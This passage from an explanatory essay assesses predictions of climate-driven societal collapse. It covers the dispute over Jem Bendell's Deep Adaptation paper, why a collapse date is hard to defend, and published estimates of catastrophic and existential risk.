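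Bendell relied on Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice scientist who expected the Arctic to lose its summer ice within a few years. Bendell wrote that this loss would eventually add 50% to the warming caused by human carbon dioxide emissions, which Nicholas and his co-authors calculate as about 0.4°C. They cite a review by David Armstrong McKay that gives only 0.15 to 0.2°C for ice-free summers, about half of which has already happened. Wadhams had also predicted ice-free summers by 2018, which did not happen.

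Warming could in theory release huge amounts of methane from frozen deposits under the Arctic sea floor. According to reviews the critics quote, a sudden release is unlikely this century, partly because microbes consume much of the gas before it reaches the air. Permafrost and sea-floor deposits in the Arctic emit roughly 2 to 10 million tonnes of methane a year, compared with about 100 million tonnes from fossil fuels. Bendell had also used data from Arctic News, a blog that once published a prediction of 20°C of warming by 2040, based on an arbitrary curve fitted to Arctic temperatures.

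**Non-linear change.** Nicholas and his colleagues argue that Bendell treats "non-linear" as if it meant "unstoppable". They point out that a child's growth is non-linear, but it slows with age. If it continued at a newborn's rate, an 80-year-old would be 100 feet tall. Climate models are also non-linear and include many of the feedbacks that Bendell describes. As the earlier formula for climate sensitivity showed, feedbacks can amplify warming without causing runaway warming.

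Bendell discussed a claim by Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist, that collapse would cause nuclear reactors around the world to melt down, driving humans extinct. The critics calculate that even if all 450 reactors released as much radiation as Chernobyl, the average dose per square mile would be far below what Ukraine received in 1986. McPherson had already predicted that civilisation would end by 2018 and that warming would kill much of humanity by 2020.

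Their most important objection is that Bendell's paper barely explains how a changed climate would bring down a society. He describes what collapse would feel like, with no water in the taps and a fear of violence, but not the steps that would lead to it.

The critics also worry that activists may see less point in cutting emissions if they believe collapse is certain. *Deep Adaptation its critics a question of reality* (2020), an outside summary of the dispute, quotes the critics' proposal to treat collapse as "a distinct possibility among a number of long-term outcomes" and work to prevent it.

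### Bendell's replies

Bendell had already answered some scientific criticism in *The worst argument to try to win* (2020). He thanked Gavin Schmidt of NASA and Wolfgang Knorr of Lund University for their comments and promised two minor corrections and two clarifications, but withdrew none of his main points. In one correction to the paper, he changed Wadhams's estimate of the extra warming from a doubling to a 50% increase.

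He responded to the 2020 critique with a revised edition of the paper, a set of annotations and an essay in openDemocracy, *To criticise Deep Adaptation, start here*. He counted 26 misrepresentations, and two of his complaints seem fair. He had not told people to give up, since he had written that cutting emissions was "more critical than ever", and he had not claimed that large amounts of methane were already escaping from the Arctic sea floor. But he had compared the methane risk to Russian roulette with two bullets loaded, which, taken literally, is a one-in-three chance of disaster.

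Bendell also argued that his critics had reduced a broad movement to one paper. Members of the Deep Adaptation Forum disagree about whether collapse is inevitable. In his annotations, Bendell rejected the label "doomism", partly because, he argued, the end of industrial consumer society would not be doom for the hundreds of millions who suffer under the present system. In *Facts on Deep Adaptation in response to a New York Times style article*, Bendell (2020) pointed to media reports that his paper had drawn people into radical climate protest.

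His strongest reply is that a judgement about collapse depends on politics, economics and culture as well as the climate, so climate scientists cannot refute it by correcting his sea ice figures. Knorr, whom he quotes in the openDemocracy essay, thinks climate scientists understand only superficially how vulnerable modern society is.

In a letter attached to the original paper, however, Bendell had called the summary of climate science its core, from which everything else followed. If the conclusion also rests on claims about society, readers need to see that part of the argument, but as of 2020 he had not published it. In the essay he calls collapse "debatable but plausible", which is close to what his critics had written, though he adds that he personally considers it unavoidable. By then, the main disagreement was over whether collapse was "inevitable", and Bendell had offered little evidence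 that it was.

### Collapse without a date

Bendell has since published more of the social argument. In *Breaking Together*, Bendell (2023) said he had been wrong in 2018 to call collapse inevitable, because it had already begun. According to Brave New Europe's review of the book, also titled *Breaking Together*, he dates the start to "sometime before 2016". In *Breaking Together for free and my launch speech*, Bendell (2023) points to a decline in most countries that began before 2015, and says climate change accelerates economic, energy and food problems.

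This version is harder to test. Bendell defines collapse as an uneven ending of the normal ways people get food, shelter, security and meaning, so a slow decline in living standards could count. Because the collapse is supposed to have begun already, there is also no future date on which the claim could be checked. World life expectancy offers a rough check. It fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, but by 2024 it was about 73 years, slightly higher than in 2019. That is hard to reconcile with a collapse that has been under way for a decade in most societies, though it does not rule out a later decline.

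The philosopher Rupert Read, who co-edited a book on Deep Adaptation with Bendell, also expects collapse. The headline of a Croatian newspaper article about him (Novak (2026), *Izvan svake je razumne sumnje da će se naša civilizacija urušiti*, Jutarnji list, 1 December 2026) quotes the claim that our civilisation will collapse "beyond any reasonable doubt", but gives no year. Read's practical proposals are much less dramatic. Read (2026), in *Invite*, introduces a report arguing that climate politics should focus on adaptation, such as preparing homes and neighbourhoods for climate impacts. Those measures would be worth considering even if the chance of collapse were small.

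### Why a date is hard to defend

Anyone who predicts when a climate-driven collapse will happen has to know how fast the world will warm, how much warming society can withstand, and how people will respond.

Future warming depends on choices that governments have not yet made. This uncertainty matters most for dates late in the century, because the emissions scenarios have had little time to diverge by 2050.

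Nobody knows the level of warming at which a society would fail, or whether there is one. Suppose world civilisation had such a threshold, somewhere between 2 and 3°C. The medium scenario passes 2°C around 2050 and 3°C around 2110, so the date would be uncertain by 60 years even if we knew exactly how the climate would respond. Researchers cannot yet give a reliable date even for the shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which is a physical system. Societies are harder to predict because they can change their behaviour in response to forecasts.

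People may act on forecasts. A famine warning can lead governments to store grain, which makes famine less likely, or to ban exports, which makes it more likely elsewhere. A forecaster would have to predict these reactions as well.

Industrial civilisation has never collapsed globally, so researchers have no past cases from which to estimate how often this happens. If an event has not occurred in n years, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on its yearly probability at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Two hundred years without a global collapse therefore give a limit of 1.5% a year. At that rate, the chance of a collapse by 2050 would be about 30%, but the same record is also compatible with a chance close to zero. The rule applies only if the yearly risk stays constant, and a warming climate could raise it.

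Several predicted dates have passed without a collapse, and the peaks and declines projected by World3, the model behind the 2040 headline, have shifted repeatedly. These failures are a reason to distrust the methods, but they are little evidence about whether civilisation is safe, because the danger can be real even if the predicted year is wrong.

### Does scientific caution hide the danger?

Many people who expect collapse think scientists habitually understate the risk. In a 2007 article on sea-level rise, the climate scientist James Hansen called this "scientific reticence". In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued that climate researchers tend to err "on the side of least drama", because their profession values restraint and considers a false alarm worse than an understatement. Nicholas and colleagues accept that this tendency exists and that the IPCC has sometimes been slightly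 too conservative, for example on sea-level rise.

The way the IPCC presents its results may add to the problem. Spratt and Dunlop complain that its reports give precise figures for what models can simulate but describe more severe possibilities only in words. Policymakers and journalists then remember the figures.

Spratt and Dunlop also had a good example in the IPCC's 2018 report, which expected warming to reach 1.5°C around 2040, while Xu and others expected it around 2030. With warming now at about 1.4°C and rising by 0.2 to 0.3°C per decade, the earlier date looks more accurate. They attributed the faster warming partly to accelerating emissions, but as Peter Kalmus noted for Science Feedback, exponential growth in carbon dioxide produces only a steady rise in temperature. Cleaner air is a better explanation, because sulphate pollution reflects sunlight and had been hiding some of the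 warming.

Spratt cites more recent evidence, including Gavin Schmidt's statement that no year had confounded climate scientists' predictions more than 2023. The fall in Antarctic sea ice that year was five standard deviations from the average, and some models could not reproduce recent summer extremes. Katharine Hayhoe, another climate scientist, said researchers had long suspected that their projections underestimated extremes, and that recent events had probably confirmed this.

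The evidence of understatement is fairly strong for extreme weather and ice, but much weaker for global average temperature. Spratt himself notes that the latest generation of models projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade from 2015, which matches the faster recent rate. Nicholas and his co-authors cite a review of 15 older models that found no systematic error in either direction.

Not all scientists are reticent about extreme outcomes. *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* discusses them, and *The 2025 state of the climate report* (2025) calls sounding the alarm an ethical responsibility. Bold predictions can also help a career. Nicholas and colleagues argue that Wadhams became prominent by making them.

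Bendell extends the argument from scientists to everyone who works on the environment. He suggests that they avoid the subject of collapse because they fear death, have invested in the present system, or work for organisations that need to look effective. Some of this may be true, but a motive for denying collapse is not evidence that it will happen, and people who have built a movement around collapse also have motives for predicting it.

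Even if projections greatly understate future warming, correcting them would not support the early collapse dates. If the world warmed 50% faster from now on than in Hausfather's medium scenario, it would be about 2.3°C warmer in 2050 instead of 2.0°C, and 3.7°C warmer in 2100 instead of 2.9°C. The danger late in the century would be far greater, but warming in 2050 would still be well short of the 3°C in the Breakthrough scenario.

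In *Collision Course*, Spratt now criticises both "poorly-informed doomerism", which he thinks undermines the case for taking collapse seriously, and campaigners who insist on good news. He still considers collapse a real and growing possibility, and writes that there is no evidence that current societies can be supported at 3°C. Like the actuaries' approach, this argument puts the burden of proof on those who expect societies to survive, but it does not establish how likely collapse is.

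### Estimates of the odds

Published odds are easy to misread because they refer to different outcomes. Fortune's *Worst case climate scenarios dangerously underexplored* (2022) reports Kemp and his co-authors' complaint that people use labels such as "existential risk" without defining them adequately. Three sources do define what they estimate.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the odds that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. John Halstead, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, reviewed the climate literature in the book-length *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022) and considered direct and indirect risks separately.

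In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts, debated them for several months and revised them. About half were experts on particular risks or on existential risk in general. The others were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

| Source | Outcome | Cause | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
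| Ord | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Climate change | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Halstead | Human extinction at any time | Direct effects of climate change | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 |
| Halstead | Existential catastrophe | Indirect effects of climate change, such as war | About 1 in 100,000; hard to get above 1 in 1,000 |
| Tournament | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | Any cause | Superforecasters 9%, experts 20% |
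| Tournament | Extinction by 2100 (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Any cause | Superforecasters 1%, experts 6% |

Ord's figure is a considered judgement, and he warns that his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. It is also a poor guide to the chance of a temporary collapse. To use invented numbers, if climate change had a 2% chance of killing a quarter of humanity, and civilisation failed to recover in one such case out of 20, the chance of an existential catastrophe by that route would be 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. Someone could therefore agree with Ord and still think a disaster that killed two billion people was 20 times as likely as an existential catastrophe.

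Halstead's lower figures depend on his argument being sound. If there is a 1% chance that he has missed something important, and the risk in that case is 1 in 1,000, that possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, as much as his entire best guess. Similarly, a commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Climate change*, a career-advice article, does not expect climate change to cause a collapse, but suspects that if it did, the reason would be something nobody had thought to include.

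The tournament's percentages are much higher partly because they cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasters estimated the chance of more than 10% of people dying, an outcome close to what Kemp and colleagues call global decimation. But the organisers did not ask for a separate probability that climate change would cause it, so the 9% and the 20% are not the odds of a climate catastrophe.

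Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has tested whether their skill extends to 2100. The two groups' estimates of extinction risk also differed sixfold, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Because people who had studied one another's arguments still disagreed this much, the figures are best treated as systematically collected opinion.

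Two newer surveys asked climate scientists about catastrophic impacts and warming, but neither produced a probability of societal collapse. *Nature* surveyed IPCC authors in 2021, and 82% of the 92 who replied expected to see catastrophic impacts of climate change in their lifetimes. The survey did not define "catastrophic", so respondents could have counted a disaster in one region. In 2024 *The Guardian* asked 380 senior IPCC authors and editors how much warming they expected, and 77% chose at least 2.5°C, which is close to the projections for current policies.

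Members of the public are often more pessimistic than the forecasters. In the openDemocracy essay, Bendell cites pre-pandemic research in which half of British and French people expected societal collapse within 20 years. In a 2021 survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. These percentages measure how many people hold a belief, and most respondents had no special knowledge of the risk.
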